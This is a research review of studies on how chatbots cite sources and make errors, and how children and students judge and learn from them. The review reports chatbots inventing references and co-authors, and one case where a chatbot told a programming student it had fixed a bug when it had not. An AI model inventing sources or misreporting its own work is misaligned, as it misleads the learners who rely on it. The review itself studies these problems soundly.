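Chatbots still often invent references when they have to produce them without searching. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four databases, and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. When the models named a real paper with a working identifier, they typically got the journal, year and first author right, but about half of these references had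 a wrong author list, usually because the model had invented the co-authors.

This test was hard because the original reference was itself fabricated in 50 of the 69 passages, so the model had no real source to name. Students who ask for well-known textbooks should see fewer made-up references.

Web search makes invented sources much rarer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten search-enabled systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open, and 3% to 13% had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to check their own links, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

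A working link can lead to a page that does not support the chatbot's statement. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured how well cited pages support assistants' answers, which they call groundedness. They asked four assistants about 100 false claims taken from fact-checkers' articles, on topics such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. Some questions were written as if by a fact-checker and others as if by someone who believed the claim. The researchers then split each answer into single factual statements and had a language model compare these with the cited pages.

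| Assistant | Statements that cited pages supported | Rated sources that were credible | Sources per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 82.8% | 75.2% | 14 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 84.5% | 71.4% | 20 |
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 86.3% | 6 |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 80.0% | 8 |

Roughly one in six or seven statements lacked support, and for Qwen Chat it was one in four. The third column gives the share of cited sources that counted as credible, leaving out websites without a rating. Few of the others were unreliable (at most 2.3%), and many had a middling rating. Perplexity cited the fewest sources and GPT-5 the most, but Perplexity's were more often credible, so a long list of sources is not a sign of careful selection.

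Newer studies differ widely on how often sources support AI-generated claims. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports that one team classed about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations in its AI Overviews. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested three models on unsolved research questions in biomedicine, nearly all the citations existed. Of those that did, only 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

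Some of this variation comes from the subject matter, since papers on an unsolved question are less likely to contain a clear answer. The studies also differ in what they count as support. When a sentence had no citation of its own, Vykopal and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the chat. *OpenBioRQ* tested whether a particular paper supported a particular claim. The difference matters because *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that support for a claim is often on a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or in a search result that the chatbot never cited. A student who can't find a claim under one link may therefore find it under another.

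A chatbot could find a fact on one page and cite another. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research into the internal workings of a model that retrieves documents before answering. The researchers found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A neat citation from a chatbot is weaker evidence of where a claim came from than a citation from a student, who has usually at least opened the book.

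Citations are also a poor guide to whether an answer is true. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the cited pages supported an answer and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on news questions and found that those that cited more often were not significantly more accurate, though six is too few to rule out a link. However, *Characterizing Web Search* found that claims supported by a cited page scored slightly higher for factuality than claims supported only by an uncited search result (3.47 against 3.33 for ChatGPT). An unchecked citation may therefore be very weak evidence that an answer is true, but it doesn't justify skipping the check.

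Chatbots now often give more citations than Ding and colleagues tested. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and found that the typical English answer had 10 to 12 citations. Few students will open 12 pages for one homework question, so they have to choose which claims to check.

### A scientist or a chatbot as the stated source

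The closest evidence on claimed roles is an experiment that changed only who appeared to be speaking. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues asked 1,059 German adults in February 2024 to imagine a friend who wanted advice on sunscreen with nanoparticles. Everyone read the same factually correct information, but half saw it attributed to a chatbot called ChatAI and half to a human scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt", on a service called Science Chat.

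| Rating from 1 to 7 | Scientist | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the source | 5.64 | 5.11 |
| Credibility of the information | 5.38 | 4.96 |

Participants rated the scientist higher than the chatbot, by about half a standard deviation for trustworthiness and a third for credibility. They also rated the scientist as more objective, which accounted statistically for most of the scientist's advantage. Greussing and colleagues had expected the chatbot to score higher, because people often think of machines as objective and free of personal interests. The chatbot's ratings were still well above the middle of the scale.

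This suggests that a claim of human expertise makes the same words more believable. A chatbot that presents itself as a physics teacher might gain some of this advantage, but probably not all, because the participants thought a real scientist had written the reply, whereas students usually know that a "physics teacher" in a chat window is a program. An acceptance test that compares introductions with and without the role could settle this.

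Greussing and colleagues also varied how the text appeared. Some participants saw it all at once under headings, while others watched a chat unfold with signs that someone was typing. The unfolding chat made both the scientist and the chatbot seem more objective and more trustworthy, although the words were the same. Because all the information was correct, the experiment cannot show whether a professor's name or an unfolding chat would lead people to accept a wrong answer.

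### What students say about sources

Most of these experiments did not use students. Ding and colleagues, Li and Aral, and Greussing and colleagues all recruited adults from the general public, whose work would not be graded. Students might check a chatbot's answers more because they lose marks for mistakes, or less because they have other assignments to finish. Two interview studies report students' own accounts but cannot show which is more common.

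In *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Ng, Siu and colleagues, 2025), 20 first-year medical students at King's College London studied anatomy once with a chatbot and once with textbook extracts and ordinary web searches. The chatbot gave no sources. Fifteen of the students joined focus groups afterwards, where several asked for references they could trace. One said the chatbot would be "more useful if references are included".

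Although these students wanted references, they had rated the quality of the chatbot's information, which came without them, about a point higher on a five-point scale than that of the conventional materials. Ng and colleagues recommend a button that reveals the sources behind an answer, but warn that it may make a chatbot look more trustworthy without making it so. Li and Aral's results suggest that this warning is justified.

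Choi, Bak and colleagues interviewed 25 American college students between April and June 2023 for *College Students' Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*. Most had used a version of ChatGPT that cited nothing unless asked, and two thirds were studying information science, so they probably knew more than most students about judging sources. One student said that with sources "you could definitely know if the information was trustworthy", because they could see where it came from. This student expected to look at the sources, but the remark also shows how easily students can trust an answer because it has a citation, without reading the source.

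Another student always checked ChatGPT's references after it had supplied references, websites and even people that did not exist. Others searched Google for the same fact or asked a professor. Several asked ChatGPT the question again in different words and took a similar answer as a good sign, though this does not verify the first answer.

Whether students checked depended heavily on the task and the time available. They took more care over coursework than over recipes, and one said they would "probably not" evaluate an answer they needed quickly. An unopened citation is therefore not always a sign of trust.

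Recommendations from other people are a clearer example of social proof than citations, and they also appear in the interviews. One student said that seeing people on LinkedIn recommend ChatGPT sometimes made its answers feel correct. Another thought people prefer to trust something that sounds more human than robotic, while a third trusted ChatGPT for serious questions because it seemed less opinionated than the web. These students gave nearly opposite reasons for trusting the same program, so a teacher should ask about a student's reasons before choosing a remedy.

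### A three-step check

Checking a source means asking whether it exists, whether it contains the claim, and whether it is reliable. One answer that Agnoli and colleagues examined shows why the order matters. A parent asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake. A student might find this answer while preparing a talk on first aid.

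1. **Does the source exist?** The student opens the links beside the instruction. All the cited pages open, so the answer passes. For a book or paper, the student would search a library catalogue for the title and make sure that the authors and year match, since chatbots sometimes attach invented co-authors to a real paper.
2. **Is the claim in it?** The student searches each page for "awake" and "sleep", then reads the passages around any matches. None of the pages tells parents to keep the child awake, so the answer fails here. The student should leave the instruction out of the talk or look for another source.
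3. **Is the source reliable?** The student doesn't need this step for the instruction, because even an excellent page cannot support a claim that it does not contain. If one page had contained it, the student would look for a qualified author or a responsible public body, a date, references, and any sign that the publisher is selling something.

Students who skip the second step are easily misled. They see a hospital's name in the address, know the hospital is reliable, and assume the claim comes from there. The third step matters too, because Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers, and less on academic and government sources, than Google's ordinary top results did.

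A claim that fails the second step may still be true, but the student has no evidence for it yet. Partial support is harder to notice than a complete mismatch, and in *OpenBioRQ* it was the most common result. For example, a chatbot may write that a treatment works for children and cite a page reporting that it helped some adults. Students should therefore check that the numbers, the people studied and words such as "may" or "some" match, as well as the topic.

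A student who cannot check every claim should start with the one that would do the most damage if it were wrong. In an acceptance test, the observer can also record the last step each student completed. A student who only hovers over a link has seen its address but has not completed the first step.

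## How children differ from older students

The three-step check assumes that a student can open a page, search it and judge who published it. A six-year-old who asks a voice assistant how far away the moon is hears one spoken answer, usually without a source, and knows too little about space to notice a mistake. The child can still judge the speaker, and developmental psychologists have studied how young children do this, first with people and later with robots, voice assistants and chatbots.

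### The selective trust task

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic selective trust task, in which a child watches two informants name familiar objects. One is always right and the other is always wrong, for example calling a cup a shoe. Both then give new information, such as a name for an object the child has never seen, and the child chooses whom to believe. Preschool children tend to believe the informant who was right before. From about age four they also favour informants who are more knowledgeable, older, stronger, more familiar or nicer. Strength and niceness are trust cues that don't show whether a name is right, and a chatbot's friendly tone is a similar cue.

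The task suits studying misplaced trust because the researcher decides how accurate each informant is and can see whether the child's trust follows that accuracy. The child cannot already know the name of an invented object, so the child's choice between the names offered shows which informant the child relies on. The task also needs no questionnaire, which a four-year-old could not fill in. Researchers can replace one of the people with a machine without changing the rest of the procedure.

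However, the task gives children much better evidence than they get at home. They see several obvious mistakes about things they already know, such as a cup being called a shoe, and current chatbots rarely make mistakes like that. A child who is good at using a record of mistakes may still have no such record for the chatbot on the family tablet.

### Robots before chatbots

The first studies with robots had conflicting results about whom children prefer. *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots* summarises two of them. Li and Yow (2023) found that children aged three to five trusted accurate humans and accurate robots about equally, but trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, this preference came from the younger children. Baumann and colleagues found that three-year-olds trusted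 a human and a robot equally, while five-year-olds preferred the robot.

Stower and colleagues (2024) gave children aged three to six conflicting information from a robot and a human. The children were more likely to trust the robot, as Dolan (2024) reports in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*. Few children that age have encountered a robot, so some may have chosen it because it was new and exciting.

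The youngest children seem to consider both a machine's accuracy and how much it resembles a living agent. In *Living in a digital ecology*, 180 Chinese preschoolers, just over four years old on average, learned new words from informants that included accurate and inaccurate voice assistants and robots. The three- and four-year-olds considered accuracy, but an informant's agent-like features also influenced them.

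In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (2024), Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues studied what happens when a trusted partner starts making mistakes. They had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play eight rounds of a word-guessing game with a recorded video of either a woman or a humanoid robot. In each round, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for a strange object, the player chose a name, and the game showed which was right. The partner's first four suggestions were right and the last four were wrong. After each error, some partners admitted a mistake, some also apologised, and others said "haha I told you the wrong one".

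The older children trusted their partner less than both the younger children and the adults did, and became even more sceptical after errors. Flanagan and colleagues link this caution to starting formal schooling, when getting a word right begins to matter more.

The one exception was that the older children kept trusting a robot for longer when it apologised, although a human's apology had no such effect. An apology doesn't make the next suggestion any more likely to be right, and chatbots apologise readily. A teacher might therefore watch whether a seven-year-old who has caught a chatbot's mistake becomes more careful or just accepts the apology. The groups were small, with 28 children for each combination of partner and reaction, and 98% of the children's main caregivers had a college degree.

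### A parent in the next room or ChatGPT

In September 2026, Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University published a study of whether young children would rather ask ChatGPT or a parent, usually the person they trust most. The details come from SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), a blog post about the journal article. In 2025, the researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child could ask either their own parent, who was waiting by a phone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT's voice mode on an iPad. Only the source they picked would answer.

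Seven of the 21 questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were personal questions about the child's own history, such as what they had said when they first learned to talk. The other seven were social questions about interpreting other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing.

The researchers scored each kind of question from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always the AI). An average of 2.23 means that children chose the AI for about 4.6 of the seven questions and the parent for about 2.4, a difference of roughly 2.2.

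| Kind of question | Six-year-olds: score | Six-year-olds: AI chosen | Eight-year-olds: score | Eight-year-olds: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2.23 | 4.6 of 7 | 2.09 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Social | 2.74 | 4.9 of 7 | 2.83 | 4.9 of 7 |
| Personal | −2.60 | 2.2 of 7 | −4.26 | 1.4 of 7 |

The children distinguished between kinds of knowledge. One said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." They preferred the AI for factual questions but still took about a third of them to their parent.

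The researchers had predicted the results for factual and personal questions but made no prediction for social ones. Children chose the AI for social questions about as often as for factual ones, and the slightly higher scores for social questions were not statistically significant. Children could have seen people as the experts on people, but they may think that a question about a stare has a correct answer, just as a question about the moon does.

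Nobody asked the children why they chose as they did, so other reasons are possible. The researchers had told ChatGPT not to ask follow-up questions, while parents answered as they normally would. A child who asks a parent about being stared at may have to explain who was staring. The children had also just spent about five minutes chatting with the AI, which had their names and interests, and had no similar warm-up with their parent.

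An acceptance test would be little use for these social questions, because they have no single verifiable answer. Astor and colleagues raise a different concern, that AI could influence the words and concepts children learn to use to understand others. A parent may know that the staring classmate is new and shy, or may admit to having no idea. The study did not examine whether the AI's answers changed how children thought about anyone.

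### Knowing that a chatbot can be wrong

Of the Uppsala children, 82% said that AI could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds and, by implication, about 70% of the six-year-olds. When asked who knows the most about things, 51% of all the children chose the AI, 23% chose their parent and 26% said that both knew the same amount. The six-year-olds were evenly split, but only one of the 35 eight-year-olds said that their parent knew more.

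Astor and colleagues call it a "developmental paradox" that the older children were more aware of errors yet ranked the AI's knowledge higher. But the two beliefs are compatible, since a child can know that doctors make mistakes and still think a doctor knows more about measles than a neighbour does. ChatGPT is probably more accurate than most parents about the distance to the moon, so an eight-year-old who believes this may have better judgment than a six-year-old who doesn't.

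What children said about the AI's knowledge was the main thing that changed with age. The older children had a higher opinion of the AI but didn't choose it noticeably more often. Their score for factual questions was slightly lower than the six-year-olds' (2.09 against 2.23), and they turned to their parent more for personal questions.

Children who say that a chatbot can be wrong may not be able to tell when it is. The Uppsala study didn't test this, because it recorded whom the children asked, not whether they believed a wrong answer. But two comments suggest that some children think a chatbot makes mistakes as people do. One six-year-old said that everyone can make mistakes, and another said, "Yes, he just lied", which gives the AI a motive. Children who think this way may expect a chatbot to hesitate or look guilty when it is wrong.

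A teacher who asks a class of eight-year-olds whether AI makes mistakes will hear "yes" from nearly everyone and learn little. The teacher will probably learn more by asking what kind of question AI might get wrong and how the children would find out.

### Thoughts, feelings and a red panda

Young children readily treat a chatbot as having a mind, whereas older students often describe it as a tool. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim who kept a journal as a doctoral student), 23 children aged five and six made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. The chatbot used GPT-4 and appeared as Fluffo, an animated red panda that was supposed to live in the nearby mountains. It greeted the children by name and chatted about things such as its favourite food.

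The children then answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. Each kind of ability had five questions, so the highest possible score was 5.

| Ability | Chatbot | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing (such as understanding and learning) | 4.44 | 4.85 |
| Perceiving (such as seeing and hearing) | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Imagining (such as pretending and joking) | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Feeling (such as happiness and sadness) | 3.57 | 4.86 |

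The children rated their parents significantly higher on all four abilities, and the gap was smallest for knowing. They also credited Fluffo with most of the feelings they were asked about. The American adults in Colombatto and colleagues' study distinguished much more sharply between thinking and feeling, though the studies' scales differ too much for an exact comparison.

Age may not be the main reason for this difference. Fluffo had a moving face and a life story, and a child who says that Fluffo can be happy may mean it the way they would about a character in a picture book. Kim and colleagues did not include a plainer chatbot for comparison, but they cite earlier research in which five- and six-year-olds attributed richer mental states to robots and voice agents than older children and adolescents did.

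*What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?* (2025), by Xu and colleagues, examines what causes these beliefs in preschool and primary-school children. Kim and colleagues suggest that Fluffo seemed knowledgeable because it made up stories and asked follow-up questions, and seemed able to see because its face and gaze moved.

Children who attributed more of a mind to Fluffo did not take more turns in conversation with it, though a modest link could easily go undetected in a sample of this size. Kim and colleagues also measured blood flow at the front of the brain. Children who attributed more perception to Fluffo showed more activity in an area linked to thinking about other minds when they were alone with it, and less when a parent joined in. A parent's presence may have made Fluffo easier to interpret. But the session with both Fluffo and a parent always came last,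 when Fluffo was already familiar, and only about 17 children provided usable recordings.

Nobody tested whether the children would believe Fluffo about anything. *The Minds That Matter* comes closer, with robots described as having different kinds of mind. Children saw the robot with a "mind" as intelligent and wanted to learn from it, and saw the robot with a "heart" as kind. Children may therefore connect learning with intelligence more than with feeling, as adults appear to do. However, these were opinions about robots, and a child might still accept a wrong answer from the kind one.

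### Choosing a source, liking it and believing it

Children's preference for technology as a source of facts predates chatbots. The psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman summarise their research with thousands of children in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026). They found that by age seven, children often prefer technology to teachers, other adults and friends for science facts, current events and predictions about the future.

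Preferring a source is different from trusting it most. For *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants* (2026), Goldstein, Gattei and Calero interviewed 131 fourth- and fifth-graders, typically aged eight to 11, at three schools in Buenos Aires. Each child imagined having three hours to prepare a talk for a science class and said how they would learn about the subject. One talk was about how earthquakes form and the other about "blickets", which do not exist.

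The children chose Google, books or other non-human sources, which Goldstein and colleagues call platforms, in 73.6% of their answers. Of these choices, 88% were digital. Children who chose a platform rated its knowledge higher than those who chose a person rated that person's knowledge (5.46 against 5.06 out of 7). But those who chose a person gave higher ratings for trust (6.14 against 5.06) and expected to enjoy learning more.

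The deadline may explain why so many children chose the less trusted kind of source. When Goldstein and colleagues asked children with low expectations of a platform why they had chosen it, about half mentioned time or ease of access. Each child rated only the source they had picked, so the trust ratings for different sources come from different children and can't show that anyone distrusted their own choice.

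Children turned to people more often when they had less information, choosing a person for 33% of the talks about blickets and 20% of those about earthquakes. Of those who had started with a platform, 73% said they would switch to something different, such as asking a person, if they got stuck. Goldstein and colleagues collected these answers between November 2022 and November 2023, when few children of this age used chatbots. A chatbot can rephrase an explanation for a child who is stuck, so the same children might now see less reason to find a teacher.

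Young children may also believe a machine that gives an empty explanation. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children aged four to six preferred to put science questions to a voice assistant rather than to another child. They also trusted the assistant's explanations more, even when these were circular, such as saying that plants grow because they get bigger. The preference is reasonable, since another child of that age knows little science. Their trust in circular explanations is more worrying, because a four-year-old who notices when a machine misnames a cup may still not notice when its explanation is empty.

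### Seventy-seven pupils and a robot that got its sums wrong

*When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, is the classroom study that comes closest to testing whether children accept a chatbot's answers. The researchers took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to a primary school in Hatfield, England, where 77 pupils in Years 3 to 5 (roughly ages seven to 11) judged its answers. Pepper used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date and got 13 of the 29 prepared questions at least partly wrong.

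Each group of pupils saw 20 questions from the Year 3 curriculum, and Pepper gave faulty answers to half of them. The pupils wrote down their own answer, heard and read Pepper's, and rated it by choosing one of five faces. When Pepper was wrong, it apologised and gave the right answer, and a researcher discussed the question with the class.

The pupils correctly judged 76.5% of the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones. They accepted about 15% of the wrong answers and were undecided about the rest. If an undecided rating counts as not accepting, their sensitivity was about 1.8 and their bias about +0.2, which means they distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well and leaned very slightly towards rejection, much like Deutsch and Oca's engineering students.

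This result doesn't show that eight-year-olds judge AI as well as engineering students do. The questions came from the youngest pupils' curriculum, so the older ones should have found them easy. Pepper apologised publicly for its errors, which gave everyone reason to expect more. Pupils in the same room may also have noticed which faces their friends chose.

Pupils were better at catching Pepper's mistakes when they knew the answer themselves. Those who had answered a question correctly caught 81% of Pepper's wrong answers, while Helal and colleagues' counts imply that those who had answered incorrectly caught 64%. A pupil who has worked out that 7 × 8 is 56 only has to notice that Pepper gave a different answer, such as 54.

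The 64% probably overstates how well the other pupils understood the errors. A pupil who wrote 58 could also mark 54 as wrong because it differed from their own answer, and would reject 56 for the same reason. Comparing a chatbot's answer with one's own is a sensible check, but how well it works depends on whether one's own answer is right.

Pupils had more trouble with partly right answers, most of which seem to have combined the right result with a faulty explanation. They rated 44% of these as correct and 35% as wrong. A teacher who asks pupils only whether the final number is right would miss this difficulty, and a child who learns a faulty method may get the next sum wrong.

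### Separating age from knowledge and setting

Preschoolers, school pupils and adults all respond to signs of competence, but also to social cues that don't show whether an answer is true. Knowing the subject helps a primary pupil catch a wrong sum, just as it helped the doctoral student judge a chatbot's account of bioinformatics.

At about age 8, children start to consider how sure other people are, according to PsyPost's *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests*. One of the researchers says children would also have to adjust for a speaker's history of overconfidence, which a chatbot's uniformly confident manner makes difficult.

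Children appear to learn that chatbots make mistakes before they become concerned about privacy. Girouard and Gelman found that children younger than about 11 showed no unease about someone tracking another person's belongings, while adults consistently objected. Their studies used location trackers, so the findings are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Still, a child who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes may see no risk in telling it a secret.

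The evidence on teenagers is more limited. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students aged 10 to 18 built their own chatbots and said how much they trusted them, and the researchers scored each chatbot's design. Middle-school students trusted their chatbots more than the scores justified, while high-school students' trust was more conditional and closer to the scores. The researchers warn that the two groups also differed in setting and teaching, so age may not be the cause. Younger students may also have been prouder of what they had made.

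The same caution applies to the other comparisons. The Uppsala researchers tested the two age groups at different times, in one Swedish university city with a fairly uniform population. The contrast between factual and personal questions is more convincing, because the same children answered both kinds and the difference was large in both age groups. The Hatfield pupils all attended one school. The storytelling study is too small to estimate what five-year-olds in general believe. All the children in it were White, and at least 19 of the 23 parents had a bachelor's degree or higher.

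A better comparison would give six-, ten- and sixteen-year-olds the same kind of acceptance test, but with questions chosen so that each age group gets about the same share right without help. If everyone answered the same questions, the oldest students would catch more errors because they knew more, and the researcher could mistake that for better judgment of chatbots.

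## What happens to learning when the chatbot is wrong

In Hatfield, a researcher discussed each of the robot's mistakes with the class straight away, so the study couldn't show how an uncorrected error affects a pupil's maths. A pupil might repeat the error in the next test or soon forget it. To find out, researchers have to compare learners who received errors with similar learners who did not.

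### A statistics tutor with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, made this comparison with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from the institute where Tiffany Li works, describes the study. The researchers put the chatbot in a learning environment like the online course platform Coursera and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they saw fit. A button under each reply let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

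Even with these tools and the bonus, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, while learners whose chatbot made no errors averaged 60% to 66% on the same problems. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief in their ability to succeed. Learners who get a problem wrong after following a wrong explanation may decide they are bad at statistics, because they don't know the explanation was at fault.

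Some learners must have solved the problem despite the chatbot's error without reporting it. If those who reported an error had done as well as the error-free group and everyone else had got the problem wrong, average accuracy would have been about 9% (15% of 63%), a third of the actual figure. The other learners who succeeded may have had doubts but not reported them, worked from the textbook, or guessed well. The 15% is therefore probably a low estimate of how many errors learners noticed.

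The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that chance alone did not determine which errors each learner saw. Learners chose what to ask the chatbot, and those who asked most may have understood least and would have scored lower anyway. Li and colleagues used Bayesian causal inference to allow for such differences. In this approach, researchers list the factors that could affect both exposure to errors and results, measure them, and estimate the effect of the errors with those factors held constant. The estimate can still be wrong if they miss an important factor, but that factor would need a very large effect to explain a gap of at least 30 points.

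A more serious limitation is that learners had access to the chatbot while they solved the practice problems. Their scores show how its errors affected that work, but are weaker evidence of what the learners would believe a month later.

Deutsch and Oca's engineering students did far better, rejecting 92% of the wrong solutions. But they had studied the subject and only had to judge each solution. The participants in the statistics study were trying to learn, so checking took time away from their work. A class that does well on an acceptance test may therefore miss many more errors during ordinary study.

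### Why learners missed the errors

Li says some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. Otherwise, "they felt there was no need to check". But a student who wrongly thinks a 95% confidence interval contains 95% of the data will see no conflict if a chatbot makes the same mistake.

Other learners, especially those new to the topic, felt that the chatbot knew better and accepted its answers. Li thinks eloquent, confident replies make chatbots seem competent, which leads people to trust them. Learners with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

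This is some evidence that trust reduces checking. But Li and colleagues did not vary how human the chatbot seemed, so we can't tell whether a human-like manner made learners miss errors. Learners can feel that a chatbot knows better because it writes well, is usually right or seems like a teacher. As in the study of Python problems, learners may also have trusted the chatbot less because they caught more of its errors. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) later changed the length of the replies and how uncertain they sounded, as possible remedies.

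People with little experience of chatbots and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell most among women and among those who knew less statistics beforehand. Someone who knows some statistics may miss an error and still use the right formula, but a beginner has little besides the chatbot to rely on. The larger drop among women has no such obvious explanation. Li suggests that teachers might wait to introduce the chatbot until students have learned the basics, for example until they are revising for a test.

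### Learning from feedback that is always wrong

Another experiment from 2025 seems to contradict these results. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. The learners worked on 12 maths problems on a tutoring platform. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, with errors in none of the messages for one group, half for another and all for the third. The fourth group received no feedback.

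Learners improved significantly from a first test to a second whether the feedback was always accurate or always wrong, and both groups gained more than those without feedback. Those whose feedback was always wrong also spent longer on the problems and were more confused than those without feedback. The more errors learners received, the less accurate they thought the feedback was. Those who knew more maths beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback.

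Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback and thought harder about the maths. This is plausible, but the experiment controlled how much error people received, not whether they noticed it or how long they spent on the feedback. A message with an error may also contain several correct steps, which could have helped. Because the second test repeated the questions from the first, the gains may not carry over to new problems.

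The group whose feedback was half wrong did not improve significantly. But each group had only about 63 learners, so this result doesn't show that half-wrong feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong.

Teachers also use mistakes on purpose. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief) cites research finding that students who work through and correct faulty worked examples can understand the concepts better than students who study only correct ones. But students can correct a solution only if they know, or find out, that it is wrong. A teacher who hands out a faulty pendulum calculation and asks what went wrong has told them it contains an error, whereas a chatbot presents the same calculation as the answer.

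### When an error does harm

*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by two of the researchers behind the statistics tutor, helps to reconcile these results. Students in an introductory programming course at a large American university described in plain English what some Python code did, and software marked their descriptions right or wrong. Whatever the mark, it also showed them model answers and a labelled diagram. The students then answered slightly modified versions of the problems, which tested what they had learned.

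When the software marked a wrong answer as right, students learned less, largely because they did not notice the mistake. Many skimmed or skipped the model answers once they had their mark. Others seemed reluctant to admit an answer was wrong after the software had accepted it.

When the software marked a right answer as wrong, students who worked through the problems in a survey learned less, but those who did so in an interview did not. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that having to explain their thinking to a researcher protected the interviewees. The team relied on observation and statistical adjustment here too, because it could not ethically or practically force students to write wrong answers.

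Learners are therefore most at risk when nothing prompts them to recheck the chatbot's answer. The number of errors also matters, because a learner who catches one may become suspicious of the rest. As a rough guide, a learner might have a 15% chance of noticing each error, which was the reporting rate in the statistics study.

| Errors received | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
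| 2 (100 answers from a chatbot that is right 98% of the time) | 28% |
| 6 (half of 12 feedback messages) | 62% |
| 12 (all 12 feedback messages) | 86% |

On these assumptions, most learners whose feedback was always wrong would have noticed a problem, while most users of a very good chatbot would not. The maths experiment is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, where errors are rare. The 15% figure comes from a different subject and a different kind of error, so only the pattern in the table should be taken seriously.

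Noticing an error helps only if the learner can find the right answer. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a beginner whose program produced an error message. The chatbot said it had fixed the problem, but it had not. The student could see that something was wrong but couldn't understand the message, and the chatbot gave no guidance about the mistake. More time would not necessarily have helped this student, although it may have helped learners with short maths problems.

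The evidence is mixed on whether prior knowledge protects students from a chatbot's errors. Beginners lost more accuracy in the statistics study, but in the programming course, higher-performing students noticed fewer of the wrong answers they had accepted, and their learning suffered more. Li, Hsu and colleagues think these students may have been more confident in their wrong answers. Being good at a subject may not protect a student who has misunderstood the same point the software gets wrong.

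### How often AI tutors are wrong

Chatbot error rates vary too much by task for one figure to cover them all. In research published in 2024 and described in The Hechinger Report, ChatGPT got 47% of intermediate algebra questions wrong, 27% of college algebra questions and 29% of statistics questions. When the researchers had it answer each question repeatedly and took the most common answer, the error rate fell to 2% in both kinds of algebra but only to 13% in statistics. Current models get far fewer such questions wrong.

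A tutor also has to recognise what is wrong with a student's work, which can be harder than answering a textbook question. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, recorded 23 German children aged 9 to 13 as they learned Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. In December 2025, each child shared a screen with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and talked to it for about 45 minutes. The researchers had instructed it to act as a friendly computer science teacher and not to give away the solution. They analysed 1,170 of its replies about the tasks.

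| What the reply was like | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Sounded natural and fluent | 97.9% |
| Contained only correct facts | 63.8% |
| Gave an incorrect instruction | 19.7% |
| Contained a central factual error | 17.0% |
| Missed a mistake in the child's program | 61.5% of the 603 replies that concerned a mistake |

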